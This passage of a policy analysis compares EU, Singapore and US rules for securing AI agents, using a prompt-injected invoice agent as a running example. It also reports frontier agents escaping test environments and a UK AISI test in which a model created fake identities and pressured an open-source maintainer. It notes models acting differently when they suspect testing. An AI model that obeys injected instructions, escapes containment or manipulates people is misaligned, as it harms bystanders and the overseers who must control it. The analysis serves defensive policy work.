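The chapter on testing would also help an assessor. Its headings include the attacker's assumed knowledge, the changes during a system's life that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria. These are among the things missing from the contract that required an agent to "resist injected instructions". The standard will be far more useful if its acceptance criteria include numbers than if it leaves each vendor to set its own numbers.

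Two features could weaken the draft standard. First, a provider may substitute other measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in its documents. This avoids demanding a complete fix for prompt injection, but a lazy provider could use it as an excuse. Second, the draft leaves conventional security to other standards. The best defence against the invoice fraud is a payment service that refuses unknown accounts, which is conventional code. This defence might still count under the draft, which has a category for measures that limit the consequences of an attack. If it doesn't count, providers following the standard will concentrate on the model instead.

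CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in April, about seven months before the high-risk duties begin. Given the two missed deadlines, a careful vendor wouldn't rely on this schedule.

### A published standard without legal force

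ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is another European standard on AI security. Available since December 2025, it succeeds the specification TS 104 223 and applies to AI systems in general, including generative ones, whether or not they are high-risk. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard, but adoption did not make it law. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" for related directives or regulations, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity.

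The standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in its introduction, and never mentions AI agents, but several of its provisions suit them. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be limited to what its function needs and be assessed for risk. The invoice agent would comply, since it needs the payment tool to do its job. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions. The log would include the payment but not necessarily the hidden line.

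Provision 5.1.2-2, the most ambitious, requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Read strictly, this is as impossible for a language model to meet as SP 800-53's requirement to prevent injections. ETSI softens it elsewhere by letting operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. An assessor who reads those provisions together might accept the $10,000 limit as the company's control against fraud.

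Some of the most useful advice for agents is only a recommendation. Developers "should" log changes to prompts and other configuration that affect how a system works, which could cover an agent's notes. They should also treat a major update as a new model and retest it. Operators should be able to restore a known good state, which would presumably require backing up the agent's notes.

ETSI has also written a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate a system against these provisions, so an auditor could probably check compliance with the standard even though it isn't binding. A customer could make it binding by putting it in a contract. The standard is free to download, whereas CEN and CENELEC's draft is for sale.

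### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, it builds on a general AI framework from 2020. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, developed it for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) sets out its four dimensions:

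- **Risks:** assess them and set bounds before deployment.
- **People:** make humans meaningfully accountable.
- **Technology:** put technical controls and processes in place.
- **Users:** enable the people who use agents to act responsibly.

Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes them in more practical terms. One measure is to limit an agent's powers. For the invoice company, that could mean giving the agent read-only access to the supplier file and letting it pay only the accounts listed there. The framework applies this measure based on what an agent can do, whether its job is ranking job applicants or paying bills.

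Another measure is human accountability at critical points. For the invoice company, the obvious one is a change of bank details, which a named clerk could be responsible for confirming. But as with OWASP's "high-impact actions", the company decides which points count as critical, so it could leave this one out.

The dimension on users relies on transparency and training. Accounts staff should know what the agent may do and when to step in. Training might teach them, for example, that an invoice that looks normal on screen can contain text that only the agent reads. Such training is cheap and worth doing, but it wouldn't have prevented this fraud, because no employee looked at the email.

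Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. So the company couldn't blame the software if the real supplier demanded payment. A court might also consult the framework when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, though it doesn't have to. Inside Privacy adds that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had released a discussion paper, "Securing Agentic AI", a few months earlier, so companies there have security guidance to read alongside the framework.

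### The same company in both places

The next table compares what the company would face in the EU and in Singapore. In the EU, this depends on how the vendor sells the agent.

| | EU, agent sold only for invoices | EU, agent sold for any office task | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Transparency, if it deals with people | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Voluntary framework since January 2026 |
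| Who has most to do | The vendor | The vendor | The company using the agent |
| Human role | No requirement | People must be able to oversee and stop it | People accountable at critical points |
| Injected instructions | No requirement | "Appropriate" resistance to attack | Limited powers and technical controls |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for transparency | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None under the framework |

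The EU gives most of the work to the vendor, which knows the model and can test it. Singapore addresses the company that deploys the agent, which controls the mailbox, the supplier file and the payment tool. Singapore's choice is better for this fraud because the missing safeguard was a comparison with the supplier file. A vendor could build that check into its payment tool but couldn't stop a customer from connecting an old tool without it.

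Singapore's framework was also ready sooner. A government can publish advice on agents without first deciding who might be fined for ignoring it. The EU has spent more than three years on standards that still leave out most of the detail. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the companies most likely to let an agent use a partner's password are probably the least likely to read it.

A company operating in both Singapore and the EU could use one payment tool that refuses unknown accounts. In Singapore, the tool would be a good example of limiting the agent's powers. In the EU, the vendor of a high-risk agent would still have to produce evidence about the model's resistance to attack, even if the tool stopped a deceived model from sending money to an unknown account.

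## How US law and contracts turn NIST documents into duties

NIST can write a control precise enough to enforce, but it can't compel anyone to adopt it. Congress compels adoption through statutes, and government buyers do so through contracts. Courts and insurers may also apply a NIST document after something goes wrong. The EU gives a standard legal weight in one formal step, by citing it in the Official Journal. The United States has several routes, and which one applies to an invoice agent depends on who runs it.

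### Federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting its systems. The Act leads to SP 800-53 in three steps:

1. Agencies must comply with the security standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues and NIST writes.
2. One of these standards, FIPS 200, sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and incident response.
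3. FIPS 200 directs agencies to meet those requirements by choosing controls from SP 800-53, starting with the baseline that matches the system's impact.

SP 800-53 is a guideline on its own, but FIPS 200 requires federal agencies to apply it to all their systems except national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, which have separate rules.

Before a system goes live, a senior agency official must accept its remaining risks and sign an authorisation to operate. Each year the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security programme, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the results. If an agency does badly, the official can withdraw the authorisation, which takes the system out of service, and OMB can use its influence over the agency's budget, but the agency isn't fined.

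An agency that runs an AI agent therefore already has to apply the general controls for least privilege and separation of duties. NIST hasn't finished its overlay for agents, and finishing it wouldn't automatically make it mandatory, because FIPS 200 refers only to the catalogue and its baselines. OMB or the agency's own policy would have to require the overlay.

Under FISMA, the Department of Homeland Security can bind civilian agencies more quickly by issuing binding operational directives, which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, writes. The changelog of FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services, records its response in June to a directive on which security updates to install first (FedRAMP, 2026). A similar directive could set a date by which agencies must stop AI agents from paying unconfirmed accounts.

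### Cloud services

An agency would probably rent its agent's model from a cloud supplier. FedRAMP vets such services centrally, under the FedRAMP Authorization Act and an OMB memorandum, so that each agency doesn't have to vet them from scratch. A supplier needs FedRAMP certification only if it wants federal customers, and can lose it by breaking the rules.

Some of those rules are very easy to test. FedRAMP (2026) found that warnings about an emergency directive had failed to reach suppliers because inboxes were badly maintained. Suppliers must now receive and deal with its messages promptly to keep their certification, and FedRAMP checks this by sending test messages. None of the rules for AI agents in NIST's drafts so far is as easy to check or has such a clear penalty.

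Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, an agency that wants to use a certified service must still authorise its own system, review the supplier's guide to secure configuration and set the relevant options. The agency must not require information from the supplier beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP.

That restriction is sensible, because suppliers used to answer much the same questions for one agency after another. But it makes the gaps in FedRAMP's own requirements matter more. A security officer who wants evidence of how a model behaves when it reads hostile emails may need approval from the top of the agency to demand it.

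FedRAMP is also moving away from SP 800-53's format. Its older process, Rev5, follows the catalogue's fifth revision control by control. The newer process, 20x, measures outcomes through "Key Security Indicators". *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that under the new rules FedRAMP largely expects suppliers to define and justify their own security methods. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP opened 20x to all suppliers and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

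NIST's overlays are due in 2027 and would have fitted Rev5 well, but by the time one for agents exists, most new suppliers will probably be going through 20x. FedRAMP would then have to turn the overlay's requirements into indicators before they affected anyone.

Several AI companies have earned certifications under FedRAMP 20x. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full certification at Class C, which is roughly the old moderate level. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot, Google's Gemini for Government has one at the lower Class B, and Anthropic has begun the process.

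Since August 2025, FedRAMP has given priority to some AI services, but only to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and had to keep each customer's data separate. None of the criteria covered what a model may do with an agency's tools. FedRAMP's changelog up to 16 November 2026 lists no rules specific to agents. Since 2 November, however, its marketplace has shown which third-party resources each service relies on and whether those resources are certified, which a buyer could use to find out whose model is inside an agent.

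### Defence contractors

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, binds its suppliers through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. Under this clause, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, must follow NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, derived largely from SP 800-53's moderate baseline.

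The first requirement of SP 800-171 limits access to authorised users, devices and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and the last phrase describes an agent fairly well. However, the document is meant to protect the confidentiality of government information, so it may not cover a contractor whose agent sends $8,400 to a stranger. The contractor has lost its own money and may not have disclosed anything.

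For years contractors mostly assessed themselves. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to add outside checks. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) traces CMMC's legal basis to a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 170. Under CMMC's second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an independent assessment to win a contract.

The Department of War suspended CMMC Phase II on 13 July. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that the department estimates an assessment costs about $105,000. The suspension does not reduce the separate cost of meeting SP 800-171, which is about $148,200 for a small business in the first year. Department guidance confirms that self-assessments remain compulsory. Contractors must still post their scores, and a senior official must affirm compliance each year.

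A task force is now considering reforms. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half in favour of the pause. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on point-in-time assessments. That would suit agents, whose models change often. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) says the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

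### A false score and a $4.6 million settlement

Self-assessment has force because lying to the government about the results is expensive. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The Act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, and whistleblowers who bring a case receive part of the money recovered.

Fuentes and colleagues cite a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores. The contractor was MORSECORP, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Justice Department announced the settlement in March 2025. A contractor's score starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. According to the department:

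- In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104.
- In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142.
- The company corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.
- For several years it had used an outside email host without making sure that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline.
- For three years it had no consolidated written security plan for its systems.

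The whistleblower received $851,000. The company paid millions of dollars over a document that NIST calls a guideline, and the government did not need to show that anyone had broken into the company's systems.

The case also shows the limits of this route. The Act punishes false claims, so a contractor that honestly reported −142 might lose its contracts but would not be liable for misreporting its score. None of the 110 requirements specifically addresses instructions hidden in an email, so a contractor could run the invoice agent and still truthfully report a perfect 110.

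Lawyers expect the suspension of outside assessments to make such cases more likely. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* says the risk may grow now that self-assessment is the main way to verify compliance. Fuentes and colleagues add that passing an outside assessment would have given a contractor evidence to defend itself. Both firms advise contractors, so they have some interest in giving this warning, but the reasoning is sound.

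### The Pentagon's unfinished AI framework

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to extend these rules to AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and make contractors follow it, by amending the defence procurement rules or by "other similar action". As far as feasible, the framework must draw on NIST's 800 series and extend existing programmes such as CMMC.

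If NIST finished its overlay for agents, section 1513 would offer a direct way to make it binding on some contractors. The section's framework must cover tampering by adversaries, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, which all matter for agents. But the section never mentions agents, and much of it concerns the theft of valuable models. It calls for the most capable systems to get the strictest protection and directs the Secretary to weigh security against any slowdown in AI development.

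Section 1513's definitions exclude the invoice agent in most cases, because they cover AI that the department acquires and the contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. A defence contractor that makes aircraft parts may use an agent to pay its own suppliers, but the department has not acquired that agent.

The section sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. It adds that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took effect in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, its requirements would take effect in late 2031. Those requirements are supposed to extend CMMC, which the department is now rewriting.

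### Courts, regulators and insurers

Most companies have no federal contracts, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts and insurers to hold them to NIST's standards. Their digest cites no cases, though some cases help test the idea.

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. A NIST document can be evidence of what a careful company would do, but a court doesn't have to follow it. A court can also require more than the industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

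A court deciding who should bear the $8,400 loss would find case law more relevant than NIST's catalogue. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters broke into email accounts and sent a buyer false bank details, and the buyer wired them about $570,000. A federal court in Florida held that the buyer had to bear the loss because it had received conflicting payment instructions and should have phoned the seller to check. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company whose software received the email, even without an overlay for agents.

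Regulators have more trouble enforcing "reasonable" security when they can't say what it requires. The Federal Trade Commission ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme after a file of patients' data leaked. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. Detailed controls could help a regulator write a more specific order, such as one requiring a company to keep a payment tool from accepting unapproved accounts. A judge could then tell whether the company had obeyed.

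NIST's guidance will probably affect banks sooner than shops, because a bank examiner can ask why a bank ignored well-known guidance without first suing the bank. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says that NIST's work on agents is not binding but that its frameworks often shape what financial supervisors expect. For now, an examiner could cite NIST's general controls or its advice on agent identity.

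Insurers can enforce a precise control through the application form. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics company, International Control Services, which had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that the company used this authentication only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could similarly ask whether an agent can pay an account that nobody has confirmed. Asking whether the company "follows NIST's AI framework" would be much less useful, because nearly any company could say yes.

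### State laws that reward companies for following NIST

Some states give companies that follow NIST guidance a defence in court. Since 2018, companies in Ohio have had a defence against certain lawsuits over breaches of personal information if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 or the CIS Controls. The law gives companies an incentive to protect customer records, but it would not help after the invoice fraud, because the thief took money and no personal data.

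Texas extended the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The law mainly forbids intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company deceived by a fraudulent email has probably not broken this law, so it would not need the defence.

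Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI also offered a defence based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Legislators then postponed the law's effective date, so a company would have to check the current statute before relying on that defence.

These defences also depend on what counts as complying with NIST's AI guidance. The actions in it are optional, so two experts could honestly disagree about whether the invoice company had "substantially" complied.

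### Do voluntary standards stay voluntary?

The history of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework supports Wallsten and Oh Lam. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, and a presidential order required federal agencies to use it in 2017. NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015, and by the end of 2017 defence suppliers were contractually required to follow it. Fuentes and colleagues report that a proposed rule, updated in June, would apply requirements derived from SP 800-171 to contractors of all federal agencies.

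The suspended part of CMMC still influences some companies. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most respondents either had the second-level certification or were still working towards it. Some may expect the requirement to return, and some may have large customers that still want the certificate. But Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that answer its survey may be more interested in certification than most.

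A contractual duty doesn't guarantee that companies meet it. MORSECORP scored −142 more than four years after the defence department's deadline. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own scores even though those scores are at a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath with similar findings. Both firms sell compliance products, but companies have little reason to invent doubts about their own scores.

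Some standards remain voluntary for almost everyone outside government. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the system that translates website names into network addresses, so attackers can't easily send visitors to a false site. NIST published a guide to it in 2006, and OMB ordered federal agencies to adopt it in 2008. Most .com domains still don't use it. Domain owners have to do the work, while most of the benefit goes to visitors who will never notice, and few customers or insurers require it.

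Wallsten and Oh Lam are therefore right about procurement, at least when a large buyer wants the standard, but too confident about the rest of the economy. A standard for agents seems most likely to spread if customers can name a specific requirement, such as a rule against paying unconfirmed accounts, and easily check that it is met.

### The same agent at an agency, a supplier and a retailer

Suppose three organisations run the same invoice agent and receive the same email with white text. The next table shows what NIST's documents require of each.

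| | Federal agency | Defence supplier | Private retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes NIST's controls compulsory | FISMA and FIPS 200 | A clause in its contract | No general law |
| Which controls | SP 800-53 | SP 800-171, where the agent's system handles protected information | Any it chooses or agrees to |
| Who checks | The authorising official and inspector general | The supplier itself, and sometimes the government | Perhaps a customer or insurer |
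| Main penalty | Loss of permission to run the system | Loss of contracts, or damages for false claims | Loss of a contract or insurance cover |
| Agent overlay in force | None | None | None |

The agency has the best protection against this fraud, though it comes from a payment rule rather than AI guidance. Under the standard federal payment clause, the government pays the bank account a supplier has registered in SAM, the federal supplier database. An agent that paid an account number taken from an email would break that rule. The attack fails if the agency's payment software enforces the rule. If the software lets the agent enter any account, the rule alone does not block the payment, and the agency still owes the real supplier.

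The defence supplier would face a greater danger if the white text told the agent to forward technical drawings from the same mailbox. The supplier might then have to report the incident within 72 hours and explain why an agent that pays bills had access to the drawings. If the agent sends the contents of the mailbox to a model in an outside cloud, that cloud service also has to meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. MORSECORP got into trouble over the same requirement for its email host. A supplier can avoid much of this by giving the agent a separate mailbox for invoices.

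The retailer has no such duties. It probably still owes the real supplier $8,400, because paying someone else does not normally settle the debt. Its insurer may refuse to cover the loss if the policy requires a phone call before any change of bank details and nobody made one.

To make an agent overlay binding, OMB could order agencies to use it, and the Pentagon could write it into contracts, as it did with SP 800-171. The retailer's customers and insurer would have to ask for it one contract at a time.

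## Guidance, pledges and state laws for frontier developers

NIST has not yet drafted an overlay for companies that use agents, but in October it helped write guidance for companies that build them. The guidance responds to incidents at frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. These incidents began with the agents themselves rather than with a fraudster's email. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible.

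### Ten practices in five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the most agent-specific official US text so far. Its ten practices are all voluntary and fall into five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitors themselves are sound.
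- **Respond:** keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before the agent runs again.
- **Report:** work with the people affected, notify the government and tell the public.

The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they add that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) goes further and strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. The guidance may therefore apply to the invoice company, and the press release clearly covers it.

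The first practice alone contains ten measures. Two are familiar from general security work: least privilege, and an allowlist of network destinations with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Others make most sense for a system that acts on its own:

- Use single-use infrastructure, such as a machine that the operator discards after one job, and restrict agents' messages to each other to intended channels, so that they can't coordinate in secret.
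- Find and close the places where an agent could leave something that outlasts its task, and especially any route by which it could copy a model's weights (its learned parameters) or run a model unmonitored.
- Write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and build software that enforces it automatically.
- Build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

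That last expectation differs most from older practice. Suppose the invoice company has left an old bank password in a settings file. A conventional payment script would never read it, but a capable agent whose payment request has just failed might find it while looking for another way to finish the job. Forgotten access to the bank that was harmless last year can become dangerous when the company installs a better model, so an assessor should search for such access again after each upgrade.

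Automatic termination would have helped the invoice company only if something had triggered it, but the fraudulent payment looked like every other payment and went through at once. The company would have had to define "payment to a new account" as a scenario beforehand, in which case the payment tool could have refused the payment instead. Termination is more useful against an agent that works at a forbidden task for hours, as the escaped models did.

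### The links to the Cybersecurity Framework

The agencies attach codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to most of the measures, so that an organisation already using the Framework can see where each one belongs. They assign least privilege to PR.AA-05 (access permissions) and the means of terminating an agent to RS.MI-01 (containing incidents). They assign single-use machines, the search for hiding places and the network allowlist to PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use.

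The Framework's outcomes are so broad that one code covers these three very different measures. The practices make the outcomes more concrete, but an assessor who wants a test still has to follow the codes to SP 800-53, whose assessment procedures don't mention agents yet.

Two of the ten measures have no Framework code. One is the automated policy, for which the agencies cite NIST's incident response guide instead. The other is the advice to give agents instructions that set out the bounds of the task. Its lack of a code is understandable, because people don't write such instructions for software like databases.

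An auditor could test the allowlist by trying to connect from the agent's machine to an address that isn't on it. It is harder to audit whether an operator can stop an agent "rapidly", as the guidance says they should, because the agencies give no time limit. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, which is a fair reason to leave numbers out of guidance but not out of a contract.

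The later practices concern people as much as software. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have "shut down policies" on when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, but only after hearing the risks. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to sift. A gateway can still block a connection without anyone reading a log.

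The agencies also recommend partnering with independent external auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. Those firms probably know more than the research groups about intrusions but less about how models behave, so a developer that can afford both would do well to hire both.

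### What counts as a control incident

NIST's older incident guide assumed an attacker, as several commenters complained in the spring. The October text's "SI control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls or its explicit or implicit policies, even when no attacker is involved.

It makes sense to include implicit policies because no operator can list every forbidden act. For example, an accounts manager who tells an agent to pay suppliers may not mention credit lines, but would be appalled if the agent opened one in the company's name.

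In a footnote, the agencies treat actions caused by a backdoor planted in the model as instructed, just like those caused by prompt injection. The invoice theft is therefore a cybersecurity incident rather than primarily a control incident. The agencies' general distinction is that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The invoice case does not fit this distinction well, because the attacker targeted the agent and the agent then sent the money.

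The categories are worth keeping apart because they call for different responses. If an agent does something nobody asked for, the fault may lie in the model, so the developer and its other customers need to know. If an outsider tricked the agent, the first priority is to block the trick. Records that mixed the two would contain so much fraud that the rarer and odder cases of agents acting unasked might be hard to find.

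The invoice company can't tell which kind of episode it has until someone finds the white text. One episode can also contain both kinds. If the deceived agent had then deleted the email without being instructed to, the payment would count as instructed and the deletion as uninstructed. In every case, the company should keep the evidence and suspend the payment tool before debating which label applies.

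NSA describes control incidents more loosely in its press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The invoice theft fits that wording because the accounts manager never meant to pay a stranger. But an agent that broke out of one test machine into another in the same laboratory might not, although the full definition covers actions whether or not they affect an outside party. A company that keeps a register of incidents should use the full definition.

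NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If the invoice agent tried, unprompted, to raise its own $10,000 limit and the payment tool blocked the attempt, the company would lose nothing but would learn that its agent may try to change its own limits. The agencies advise each organisation to set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two laboratories may classify the same kind of event differently, one as a serious incident and the other as a near-miss.

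### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models to find risks before they reach the public. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI says it tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what an attacker could do with them. In late July, some agents in one such test began acting against real people.

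Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, quotes AISI's counts. The institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Scientific American, the agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. AISI's technical report, which the developer Simon Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. AISI was unsure how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

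This was a control incident under the October definition. Nobody had told the model to approach a maintainer. AISI had given it internet access, so it had little need to break through a technical barrier, and the main limit it broke was implicit.

Several of the practices are relevant to the case. AISI described its own repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), about two weeks before the US guidance appeared, and its measures were similar.

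| Practice | What happened in July | What AISI did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict network access | The agents had access to the open internet | Tightened the controls on that access |
| Monitor for unexpected activity | The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th | Began monitoring tests as they run |
| Strengthen containment before resuming | AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests | Resumed most testing around the end of September, after a first phase of security work |
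| Share information publicly | The investigation catalogued 19 actions | Published an account on 4 August |

A simple allowlist might not have been enough. The agent used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a tester could easily have a good reason to let agents read code there. Permission to reach the site would also have let the agent open an account and submit its own code, unless the gateway distinguished downloading from posting. The invoice agent presents the same problem, since it stole through a payment tool it was supposed to use.

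Clear instructions look even less reliable. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Telling a model that someone is real differs from forbidding it to contact them, so this doesn't directly test the advice to give agents clear bounds. Still, after that result, an operator would be unwise to rely on a sentence in the prompt. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they believed they weren't.

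### Advice for companies that deploy agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint advisory of about 1 May 2026, is more useful to the invoice company than the October practices. The Australian Signals Directorate published it with CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers an organisation's decision to adopt an agent, whereas the October practices start after that decision, and it treats a deceived agent as a central danger.

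The May advisory is also more specific about identity. According to the trade news site TechInformed, it recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends that operators make agents and services prove their identities to each other on every connection, keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to an authorised role, and deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. TechInformed places these controls within zero-trust architecture, an established approach in which a program is not trusted merely because of its location on the company's network.

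An assessor could test the registry rule by presenting an unregistered key, so it is at least as auditable as the October allowlist, though neither document is binding. The rule would not have stopped the theft, because the invoice agent would have been in the registry.

### The people on the receiving end

The open-source maintainer in AISI's case had no contract or other agreement with anyone involved. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the October guidance on behalf of people in that position, and its summary calls them "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response, and so has some interest in victims wanting more help.

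The agencies' guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and a measure under another practice advises developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents, but both are voluntary. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know that the intruder is an escaped agent, or whose agent it is, so it may not know which developer to contact. Only the developer's logs are likely to link the agent to the intrusion, so prompt notice from the developer would help the victim more than a reporting channel.

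The slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at NIST's incident workshop in May, distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. Neither necessarily reaches the victim. NIST's November bulletin on the workshop lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify, and a bystander such as the maintainer does not belong to any of these groups.

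### The White House Accord

On 29 September, before the practices appeared, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

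1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

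The arrangement resembles the way banks and listed companies check their accounts. Its strength, like theirs, is that an engineer who finds a weakness can report it to someone other than the manager who wants the model released. The second, third and fourth layers are also easy to audit, because the auditor only has to check simple facts, such as whether the company has an outside auditor.

The first layer is the weak one, because the other three only check whatever the company has put there. The accord includes a promise that models won't hack anything, but it names no allowlist, gateway or other mechanism for achieving that outcome. The October practices would fill much of that gap if the companies adopted them.

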